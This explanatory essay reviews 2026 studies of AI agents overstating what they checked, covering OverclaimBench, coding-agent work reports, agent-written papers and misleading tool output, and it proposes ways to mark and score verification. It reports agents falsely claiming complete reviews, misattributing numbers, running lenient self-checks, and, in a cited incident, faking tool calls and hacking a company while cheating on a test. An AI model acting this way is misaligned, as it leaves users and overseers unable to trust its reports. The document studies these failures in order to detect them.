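Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents overstate what they checked. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review and requires a one-page brief. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files), an infrastructure review, a decision on whether to release a payments service, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. The agent must explain how it scoped its review, and nothing in the prompts pressures it to lie. Each task's files fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so lack of room doesn't explain why they skipped some.

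The researchers also tested four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of the twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

To decide whether an agent had looked at a file, the researchers listed the lines that appear in that file and in no other. They counted the file as looked at if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or printed several files at once. Seeing only the filename did not count. This standard is generous, since an agent that saw one such line of a 500-line file counts as having looked at the file.

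Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. For each of these 774 runs, a language model compared the agent's final report with the list of untouched files. In 152 runs the agent admitted that its review was incomplete, and in 409 it falsely claimed a full review. In the other 213 it did neither, leaving the reader to assume it had covered everything. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the omissions misleading. Together, these account for 80.4% of the incomplete reviews.

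| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

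Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews than the weaker ones. The explicit claims are stronger evidence of a problem than the omissions, because an agent can sensibly review a folder with targeted searches, and a brief that doesn't mention coverage isn't strictly false. The omissions are still a failure, since the prompt included a question about scope.

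The researchers also planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as code that stored full payment card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find, so the rates partly reflect which tasks the agents were doing. Skipped files may not explain the whole gap between 58.2% and 32.4%. Still, agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't.

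An agent can also read a file without checking it. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form, which removed the error. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suspect that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof it was given. OverclaimBench wouldn't count this as an overclaim because the model had opened the file, so its rates leave out some false claims of checking.

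Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations for overclaiming but didn't test either. Training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, because the graders couldn't tell whether the agent had done the work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and never had to learn the difference between doing work and reporting it.

We shouldn't take 80.4% as the rate for ordinary work. The test had only five tasks, and the researchers made them long, with scattered defects, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably lead to overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. They are keeping the files private to keep future models from training on them, so outsiders need permission to repeat the test exactly.

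### When subagents do the reading

Some agents can give parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. The user then relies on the main agent, which may itself be relying on a subagent's unchecked report. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same five tasks, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
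|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Share of all reviews that were misleading | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Using subagents made a misleading report less likely overall, because more reviews were complete. But when a review was incomplete, the main agent hardly ever admitted it. It may not have known which files its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A main agent could avoid this by comparing the list of files with its subagents' logs before writing the report.

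### False reports in everyday coding work

AI companies have known about false reports for some time. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have taken actions it had never taken. OpenAI later tried to train this behavior out, but Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models, released after that, still claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models now include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work.

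In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the agents' earlier tool calls and results. They found that 37.2% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work, whereas 55% of all OverclaimBench runs produced a misleading report. We would expect a lower rate on ordinary tasks, but the two studies also measure different things. Yang and colleagues count claims that the record merely fails to support, including mistaken explanations of a bug's cause, so the rate of overclaims in their sample is probably below 37%.

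They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work and running real tests. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Another agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the finished code to the wrong repository, a mistake that none of the tests could have detected. Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time.

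An agent may also claim success when it has failed. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's grading code on five agents' saved work. Out of 97 tasks, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed success on 17 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 55. Not all of these are overclaims, because an agent can believe that a wrong answer is right. On a second benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made fewer false claims than the versions before them, though only the drop for GPT was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

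### When a tool misleads an honest agent

An agent can describe its execution record accurately and still mislead the user, because the record may be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool fetched at most 20 and its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive had 4,772. The search worked correctly, but the code that turned the results into text didn't mention the limit, and the agent couldn't see that code.

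Jeffries identified four kinds of misleading message in this system and wrote a clear version of each. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered questions using either the misleading or the clear version. Each percentage in the table comes from 120 answers.

| What the message left out | Answers with an unsupported claim, misleading wording | Answers with an unsupported claim, clear wording |
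|---|---|---|
| The search covered only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut off | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The ID number was for a document, not a page scan | 100% | 94% |

Jeffries calls all these claims overclaims, but some of them are consistent with the agent's record. For example, one tool reported that it had "Searched the FULL text" of a document when it had stopped partway through. An agent that then tells the user a word doesn't appear in the document is only repeating the tool's report.

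Clear wording hardly helped agents report the right ID. The user wanted the ID of a page scan, which the output didn't contain, and most agents gave a document ID instead, even when the message labeled it as a document ID. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the difference between the two kinds of ID. In this archive, nearly every document ID was also the ID of some unrelated scan, so a wrong number would bring up an unrelated page instead of an error message.

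Asking a second model to check the answer didn't solve the problem. Jeffries wrote false answers and asked three models whether the tool's output supported them. For the three kinds of message other than ID numbers, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 judgments when they saw the misleading wording, and rejected them in all 90 when they saw the clear wording. With the misleading wording, f, the chance that a false claim passes, was 1 because the models were reading the same text that had misled the agent.

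Jeffries also tested verifying models on 46 false answers that agents had written. When the models saw only the tool's output, they accepted 96% of the answers as supported. When Jeffries added the missing facts, they still accepted 61%, because they were judging whether the output supported the answer. When Jeffries gave them the facts and asked whether the answer was correct, they rejected every answer.

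These rates don't show how common misleading messages are, because Jeffries chose cases from one system where the problem was already known. The clear messages also included some instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word is absent, which may account for part of the improvement. The agents had to answer from a single result, while a working agent could investigate further, for example by searching 1920 one month at a time. If it found more than 20 different documents, it would know that the first list was incomplete.

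Jeffries also wrote a prompt that has a coding agent compare a tool's messages with what the tool's code does. The comparison revealed similar problems in two popular open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. In Hermes, a file search cut long lines off at 500 characters without indicating that anything was missing.

### Papers that don't match their experiments

A research paper makes many claims about its authors' own work, such as how many times they ran an experiment. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make these claims truthfully. Nine agents were each given 15 open research problems, most from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, the agent had to run experiments, write a paper, and hand over its code and logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, and none met all the scientists' requirements.

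In 90 papers the description of the work didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the logs, and in 68 the agent claimed to have finished work that it hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these problems. A single violation was enough to fail a paper, so four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers failed even though it passed 97.8% of the individual integrity items. Nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers failed, as did eleven of Claude Opus 5.5's and every paper from the other six agents.

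Lee and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the judge, so it graded its own papers along with the rest. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges rated OpenAI's agents the most reliable, so favoritism probably doesn't explain their lead. However, the figure of 114 depends on which model is judging.

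Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that few of the false numbers were pure inventions. They traced a sample of numbers back to the agents' files and found 53 that the relevant experiment didn't support. Of these, 47 appeared somewhere in the files, but as the result of something else. One agent reported a baseline method's score as that of its own new method. Another reported a figure of 1.57 that matched only a line recording how long a step had taken. In other papers, agents exaggerated slightly, for example by claiming ten repetitions of an experiment when they had run nine.

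Many agents checked their work before submitting it, but not strictly enough. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that everything had run. This program took its list of expected experiments from the first program instead of the plan, so it couldn't detect any that were missing from the schedule. It reported that 41 out of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

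In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied another set of agent-written reports, which came with code for improving published machine-learning methods. They had to exclude 92 of the 188 projects, mostly because data or other files were missing. They checked the remaining 96 by hand with help from AI, first comparing each report with its code and then running the code.

In 28 projects, the report didn't match the code. Rerunning the code reproduced the reported numbers in only 33 projects, though many failures had practical causes such as missing files or broken programs. Of those 33, 25 also had code that matched the report, and eight did not. In one project, the report credited an improvement to one technique, but the code used another. Someone who only reran the code would have confirmed the result without noticing the mismatch.

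Shen and colleagues also built an automated auditor, ReAgent, which performs both kinds of test. When it compared reports with code, it found 23 of the 28 inconsistent projects but wrongly flagged another 16. It was right about 78% of the projects, not much better than the 71% it would have scored by calling every project consistent. When it ran the code, it was right about 91%. ReAgent may be useful for choosing which projects a person should inspect, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the inspection.

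### What the execution record adds

Auditors do much better when they can see how the work was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test by Luo and colleagues in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the methods of agent-written research. The auditors were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone, where guessing would give about 50%, and 81.5% of the time with records of the work.

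An auditor also has to know what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra reports written by coding agents, along with records of the agents' work. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%. When they had it check each report claim by claim for the kinds of error the researchers had seen before, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

Finding a reported number in an agent's record doesn't show that the number is supported, because it may come from the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a search accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. Their own program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the agent's files. It certified 85 numbers, and human annotators agreed that 78 of them came from the right source. But it missed many good numbers, and most of those it didn't certify were also traceable.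 An auditor should therefore treat an uncertified number as unchecked rather than unsupported.

The record must also be genuine. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organization, into an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An execution record is therefore much better evidence if separate software writes it and the agent can't edit it.

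## Marking what was checked and what was not

An agent's execution record may run to thousands of lines, and most readers see only the report, so the agent has to mark in the report which claims it checked. A useful mark includes what the agent did, which part of the claim it tested, what result it got, and what it assumed. The word "verified" alone isn't enough, even when it's true, because an agent might use it for a percentage it recalculated, a quotation it found in a transcript, or a sentence that two websites repeat.

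Suppose a draft of the invented drug report includes this paragraph:

> The drug costs 18% less than its main rival and cut hospital admissions by a third in a 2025 trial. The manufacturer warned doctors about side effects in March, and no serious cases have occurred since.

The paragraph makes four claims, and the agent has a different kind of support for each:

| Part of the claim | What the agent did | Result | What it assumed |
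|---|---|---|---|
| 18% cheaper | Divided one list price by the other | $410 / $500 = 0.82 | Buyers pay list prices |
| A third fewer admissions | Read the results table in the published trial | 10% of patients on the drug, 15% on placebo | The researchers counted admissions correctly |
| Warning in March | Searched for the letter | Found only the company's statement | Nothing, if it reports only what the company says |
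| No serious cases since | Searched the regulator's public database | No reports as of November 30 | Doctors report cases, and the database is up to date |

The agent can put most of this into ordinary sentences:

> The drug's list price is $410 a month, which by our calculation is 18% less than its main rival's $500. In a 2025 trial, 10% of patients who took it went to the hospital, compared with 15% on placebo, according to the published results table. The manufacturer says it wrote to doctors in March to warn them about side effects, but we could not find the letter. The regulator's public database listed no serious cases as of November 30, but we could not check whether doctors had reported every case.

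The new version distinguishes what the agent calculated, which figure came from the primary source, what a company asserted and what the agent could not check, without special symbols. It also replaces the claim that no cases have occurred with the weaker claim that a database lists none. But it takes 89 words instead of 36. In a long report, the agent could include this much detail only for the claims that matter most and cover the rest with one sentence at the start, such as "Unless we note otherwise, figures come from the cited page, and we did not recalculate them."

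### Grades from intelligence and medicine

In the Admiralty code, which NATO countries use, an intelligence analyst grades the source from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability unknown) and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth unknown). Grading the two separately could help an agent avoid trusting an unlikely claim just because it comes from a good source. The code also distinguishes "doubtful" from "cannot be judged", which many simpler scales don't. However, a source's reliability can depend on the subject, which a single letter can't show. A drug company may be very reliable about a pill's ingredients but much less so about its own conduct. A grade of 1 also doesn't show whether the confirming sources were independent.

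The US intelligence directive ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence. "Likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence describes how good the basis for the judgment is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The same analyst might give a candidate in a country without polls a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence, because one good poll could change the estimate completely. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and a research agent needs to do much the same.

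Medical researchers use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence about one outcome, such as hospital admissions, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs of unpublished studies, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Of the three schemes, GRADE shows readers the most about why a rating is low. But its rules are for questions like whether a treatment works, so an agent can't use them to rate the evidence that a company sent a letter.

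Here is how an analyst might apply the three schemes to the drug report:

| Claim | Admiralty code | ICD 203 | GRADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list price is 18% lower | No natural grade for a calculation | Almost certain; high confidence | Doesn't apply |
| The drug reduces admissions | B2: usually reliable source, probably true | Very likely; moderate confidence | Moderate, because the only trial was small |
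| The company warned doctors | C6: fairly reliable source, truth unknown | Likely; low confidence | Doesn't apply |

None of these grades records what the agent did. An agent that recalculated the trial's percentages and one that copied them from the abstract could both write "B2", so a grade can supplement the four-part mark but not replace it.

### What developers ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also says Claude should follow the standards of a good professional, which include being honest about what one did and didn't do.

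The late-2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that the model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The model should normally do so in everyday language and give numbers only if the user asks.

Both documents are mainly about how confident a model sounds. An agent could follow them and still write "probably" without indicating whether it had opened the source. Anthropic's standard for reporting what one did comes closest to requiring a record of checks, but doesn't specify what the record should contain.

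### Linking each claim to its evidence

A graph stored alongside a report can hold much more detail than a readable paragraph. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that research agents build one for each report. Its nodes represent the sources, the reasoning steps and the final claims. Each link between nodes has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts", and each "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. A reader can start from a claim and follow the links back to the passages it is based on.

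The "contradicts" links are especially useful because an ordinary citation list doesn't show contradictions. If one trial found fewer hospital admissions and another found no difference, an agent could cite both after the same sentence, and a reader would assume that both supported it, whereas the graph would show the conflict. Rasheed and colleagues consider research auditable only if checking a claim takes much less effort than producing it, and they propose four measures of how well a system meets that goal.

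An activity log is not enough, because it may show that an agent opened a paper and later wrote a sentence, but not that the sentence came from that paper. Links between sentences and their sources address this gap, but a language model usually sets the strength of each link, so what looks like a measurement is the model's opinion.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) separates the record of what a coding agent did from the interpretation of that record. The system runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results into trace records. A language model then groups these records into steps and phases and adds links such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". Ordinary software makes the trace records, so a reader can rely on them as a log of what happened. The model's groupings and links are an interpretation, which Kim and colleagues warn may be incomplete or wrong,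 so they keep the original records one click away.

In one example from Kim and colleagues, an agent added a function to a software library that finds the shortest route through a list of points. After its first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how the library handles missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The agent reported that its tests had passed, and a reviewer can see from the graph which test covered which behavior. The graph therefore shows which part of the claim the agent tested, which is the second part of a useful mark. Kim and colleagues presented two such sessions but didn't measure whether LEDGER helps people find mistakes.

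Two other systems address what happens to these links over time. In *Soei* (2026), each link the software infers comes with a confidence score and a list of the events it is based on. The event log is a chain of hashes, so changing one entry breaks every later hash, although someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain unless an outsider holds a copy of a hash. In *AutoResearch* (2026), new evidence that replaces old evidence doesn't inherit its "supports" links. Suppose an agent wrote in early November that US growth was below 4%, citing BEA's first estimate of 3.4%. When BEA revised the figure to 4.3%, a system that only swapped in the new number would have left the sentence marked as supported.

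### Semantic laundering

A claim can also come to seem better supported as it passes between agents. Suppose a subagent reads the drug company's press release and notes, "The manufacturer warned doctors in March." The main agent receives the note as the result of a tool call and writes, "Our research confirmed that the manufacturer warned doctors." It has presented the company's assertion as a finding, though neither agent checked it.

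Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim gains status by crossing a boundary that the system trusts, such as a tool call, although nothing in between added an observation or applied a validated rule of inference. In one of their examples, a model guesses with 0.65 confidence that a patient has pneumonia. The software stores the guess as an observation because it came from a tool, and the agent can then state the diagnosis as a fact. This differs from hallucination because the guess might be correct.

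Their remedy is to label tools by what their output can establish:

- Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the outside world.
- Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations.
- Generators, such as language models, produce claims, and the system should never store these as observations.

Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that circular justification is inevitable in common agent designs. The theorem assumes that the system treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets models' statements affect which claims it accepts. Given those assumptions, one model's statements can obviously end up justifying another's. The argument describes a design mistake well, but they ran no experiments to measure how often that mistake leads to errors.

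A second model's opinion is some evidence if that model accepts true claims more often than false ones, so treating it as no evidence at all goes too far. But Jeffries's reviewers provided no evidence when they read the same misleading tool message as the agent.

The observer label, meanwhile, overstates what the agent has checked. A query to a company's database shows only what the company recorded, and a web search shows only what a page contains. An agent should label the press release as an observation that the company made a statement, and keep that label when it passes the claim on. If it works out a growth rate from unaudited sales figures, it should describe the rate as its own calculation from the company's figures.

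### Saying something less specific

An agent can sometimes replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one that it can support, instead of marking the claim as doubtful. If it isn't sure that someone was born on July 24, 1897, it may still be sure of the year. The vaguer claim is at least as likely to be true, because it is true whenever the precise one is. In a 2023 demonstration, Google's Bard chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Bard would have been right to say only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

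*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) turns this into a procedure called Selective Abstraction. A model writes an answer, splits it into atomic claims and rates its confidence in each. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly less specific versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer.

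To compare this with simply deleting doubtful claims, they needed to measure how much information each method keeps. They count a claim as more informative if it fits fewer people or things:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

The database Wikidata listed about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

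Goren and colleagues tested five models on two sets of questions. They plotted error rate against the share of information kept and compared the areas under the curves, where a smaller area is better. Selective Abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on other topics, compared with deletion. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. Compared with letting the model freely rewrite each doubtful claim, the reductions were only 7% and 8%.

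Some of the improvement may come from how they counted errors. A claim counted as wrong if their checking agent found no support for it in Wikipedia, so replacing a true but obscure claim with a vaguer one could lower the measured error rate without correcting anything. The procedure also depends on the model's own confidence, so it leaves mistakes made with high confidence unchanged. A research agent could instead base its wording on what its checks found, as with the November jobs figure, where "close to zero" was safer than "employers cut jobs".

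Making a claim vaguer is a poor substitute for attributing it. If an agent changes "the manufacturer warned doctors in March" to "the manufacturer communicated with doctors", the claim still rests on the company's word, and the reader no longer knows what to look for. If the exact detail matters to the reader's decision, the agent should keep it and mark it as unconfirmed.

### Whether readers use the marks

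Detailed marks can clutter a page without changing how much readers rely on the text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, built an interface that splits a model's answer and its source papers into claims, then shows which claims lack support and what the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers edited model-written text with this interface and with ordinary citations. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail but relied on the model's text just as much. They liked the idea of the detailed breakdown, but it cluttered the screen, and they had limited time.

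Readers also tend to ignore links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of the references. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that an agent shouldn't put an important doubt behind a link. Readers are more likely to notice an attribution in the sentence itself, such as "the manufacturer says", because they read it along with the claim.

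People disagree about what a confidence label means. In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If an agent reports 85% confidence based only on memory, this reader could skip a check that nobody has done.

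Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, most with a confidence or source label, and asked how accurate it seemed on a five-point scale. Answers with a high-confidence label averaged 3.77, compared with 3.62 for a low-confidence label. That difference is small, but about the same as the difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers. The researchers put high and low labels on both right and wrong answers, so the experiment shows that labels slightly influence people's ratings but doesn't test whether accurate labels help them.

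Labels showing uncertainty can discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the model's uncertainty about each reasoning step. They clicked links 0.32 times per question, compared with 0.56 for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web less. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted in red and agreed with the model more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate. The model, GPT-4o mini, was old and its confidence was probably a poor guide to its accuracy, so better labels might have helped more.

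People seem to benefit when the text includes information about the work itself. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages from a worker who had followed an instruction to place a puzzle piece, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the placement was to be correct. With generic messages, they rated correct and incorrect placements the same. When the messages described the placement, they rated correct placements 16.8 points higher than incorrect ones. When the messages also expressed doubt, the gap grew to 27.7, about the same as when people could see the board (26.6). In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, the gap was only 8.8, so hedging doesn't always help this much.

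*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found something similar for labels on text. Readers were better at telling true from false when an indicator showed how much of the text had evidence behind it than when a plain label disclosed the use of AI. One participant compared the plain label to a warning. Another was more inclined to believe a passage because it came with a measurement of verified claims. Marks like these can therefore do harm if an agent adds them to claims it never checked.

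The easiest way for an agent to avoid blame is to hedge everything. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selective hedging works better by rewriting a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain, varying the share from none to all, and measuring how well raters could then tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedging every answer usually worked at least as well as hedging only the least confident, but both gains were small, typically below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a stronger model checked the individual claims and the researchers added its doubts to the text, scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The raters in these tests were language models, which agreed only moderately with students in a small comparison on mathematics problems.

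This result suggests that a model's sense of confidence is a poor guide to where hedges belong, and that an agent should place them based on the results of its checks. It doesn't justify hedging everything. Suppose a report makes 100 claims, ten of them false, and the reader has time to recheck ten. If the agent hedges every claim, the reader has to choose at random and will find one error on average. If the agent marks only 20 claims as unchecked, and eight of the false ones are among them, rechecking ten of those 20 will turn up four errors on average.

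To mark the right 20, the agent has to recognize when it couldn't settle a claim, and automatic checkers can fail to do this. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes a tool that checks articles against a dataset. The tool returned "unverifiable" only once in 79 claims, and never for the one claim the researchers had judged impossible to settle from the data. It called that claim either verified or misleading, while participants labeled it unverifiable in three of their five verdicts.

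## Measuring how well an agent verifies

A tester can compare an agent's marks with the truth of each claim and with the agent's execution record, and the two results can be very different. If an agent marks 100 claims "verified" without opening anything, and 95 happen to be true, its marks are 95% accurate but its record supports none of them.

### Scoring stated confidence

The Brier score, the average squared error used earlier for replication forecasts, also works for an agent's claims, and lower is better. A claim stated with 90% confidence has a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it is true and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is false.

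An agent gets the best expected score by stating the confidence it really has. Suppose a claim has a probability q of being true and the agent states r. Its expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the score is lowest when r equals q.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the claims into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true:

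ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, and N is the total number of claims. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

The third measure is AUC, which here is the chance that the agent gives a true claim more confidence than a false one, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two agents each state 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Agent A assigns 70% confidence to every claim. Agent B assigns 90% to each true claim and 60% to each false one.

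| | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1 |

A reader can't tell from Agent A's confidence which claims to doubt, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated. Agent B's percentages are wrong, but a reader who noticed that every claim it gives 60% is false could reject those claims.

ECE also depends on how the claims are divided into bins. Suppose an agent states 100 claims at 82% confidence, of which 92 are true, and another 100 at 98%, of which 88 are true. With a single bin from 80% to 100%, average confidence is 90% and 90% of the claims are true, so the ECE is 0. If the bin is split at 90%, each half has a gap of 10 points, and the ECE is 0.1. But very narrow bins contain too few claims to measure the gap reliably. In a bin of ten claims at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated agent will be off by about 10 points on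 average, by chance. With 1,000 claims, the typical gap is about 1 point. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the testers used similar bins and numbers of claims.

### How a good average can hide bad testimony

An agent may be very reliable on calculations and much too trusting of what it reads. Suppose it makes 900 claims based on calculation and 100 based on testimony, all with 95% confidence:

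| | Calculation | Testimony | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Share true | 99% | 59% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The overall ECE is zero because the agent's slight underconfidence about 900 calculations cancels its severe overconfidence about testimony. Finer bins wouldn't reveal the problem, since every claim has the same confidence. On testimony, the agent's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%.

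AUC can mislead in the same way. If the agent gave 99% confidence to every calculation and 80% to all testimony, its overall AUC would be 0.88, even though it had only learned that calculations are safer and couldn't tell good testimony from bad. A tester should therefore report each measure separately for each kind of claim, especially since Xuan and colleagues found that search tends to make agents overconfident.

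### A test that includes claims the agent can't check

None of these three measures depends on whether the agent ran the checks it reported. A fuller test would give the agent a document that mixes true and false claims, only some of which it can check with its tools. The agent would mark each claim "verified", "contradicted" or "could not check", and separate software would log every tool call.

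Most of the parts needed to measure verification already exist. OverclaimBench has planted defects and complete logs, and the impossible reproduction tasks described earlier have questions that the supplied data can't answer. The Decision Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis includes multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, a test of when models call tools, and a test of whether their decisions stay consistent when a question is reworded or negated. The last test is easy to adapt, because an agent that confirms a claim should also reject its negation.

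The uncheckable claims have to look like the others, or the agent could recognize them from their wording. Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, solved a similar problem in a text-adventure game by pairing each quest with an impossible version that had the same map and budget but no target. A tester could write claims in pairs and remove the document that would settle one claim in each pair. The agent should search a stored collection of pages instead of the live web, so that a revised statistic can't change the right answer during the test.

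Effort needs its own score, because the number of errors an agent finds doesn't reflect how much they matter. Suppose a document contains four errors that would cost the reader $50 each and 20 that would cost $1 each. One agent spends $30 on checks and finds 18 errors, including all four expensive ones. The six it misses cost $6, for a total of $36. Another agent also spends $30 and finds all 20 minor errors, but it misses the four expensive ones, which cost $200, for a total of $230.

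### An example with 110 "verified" claims

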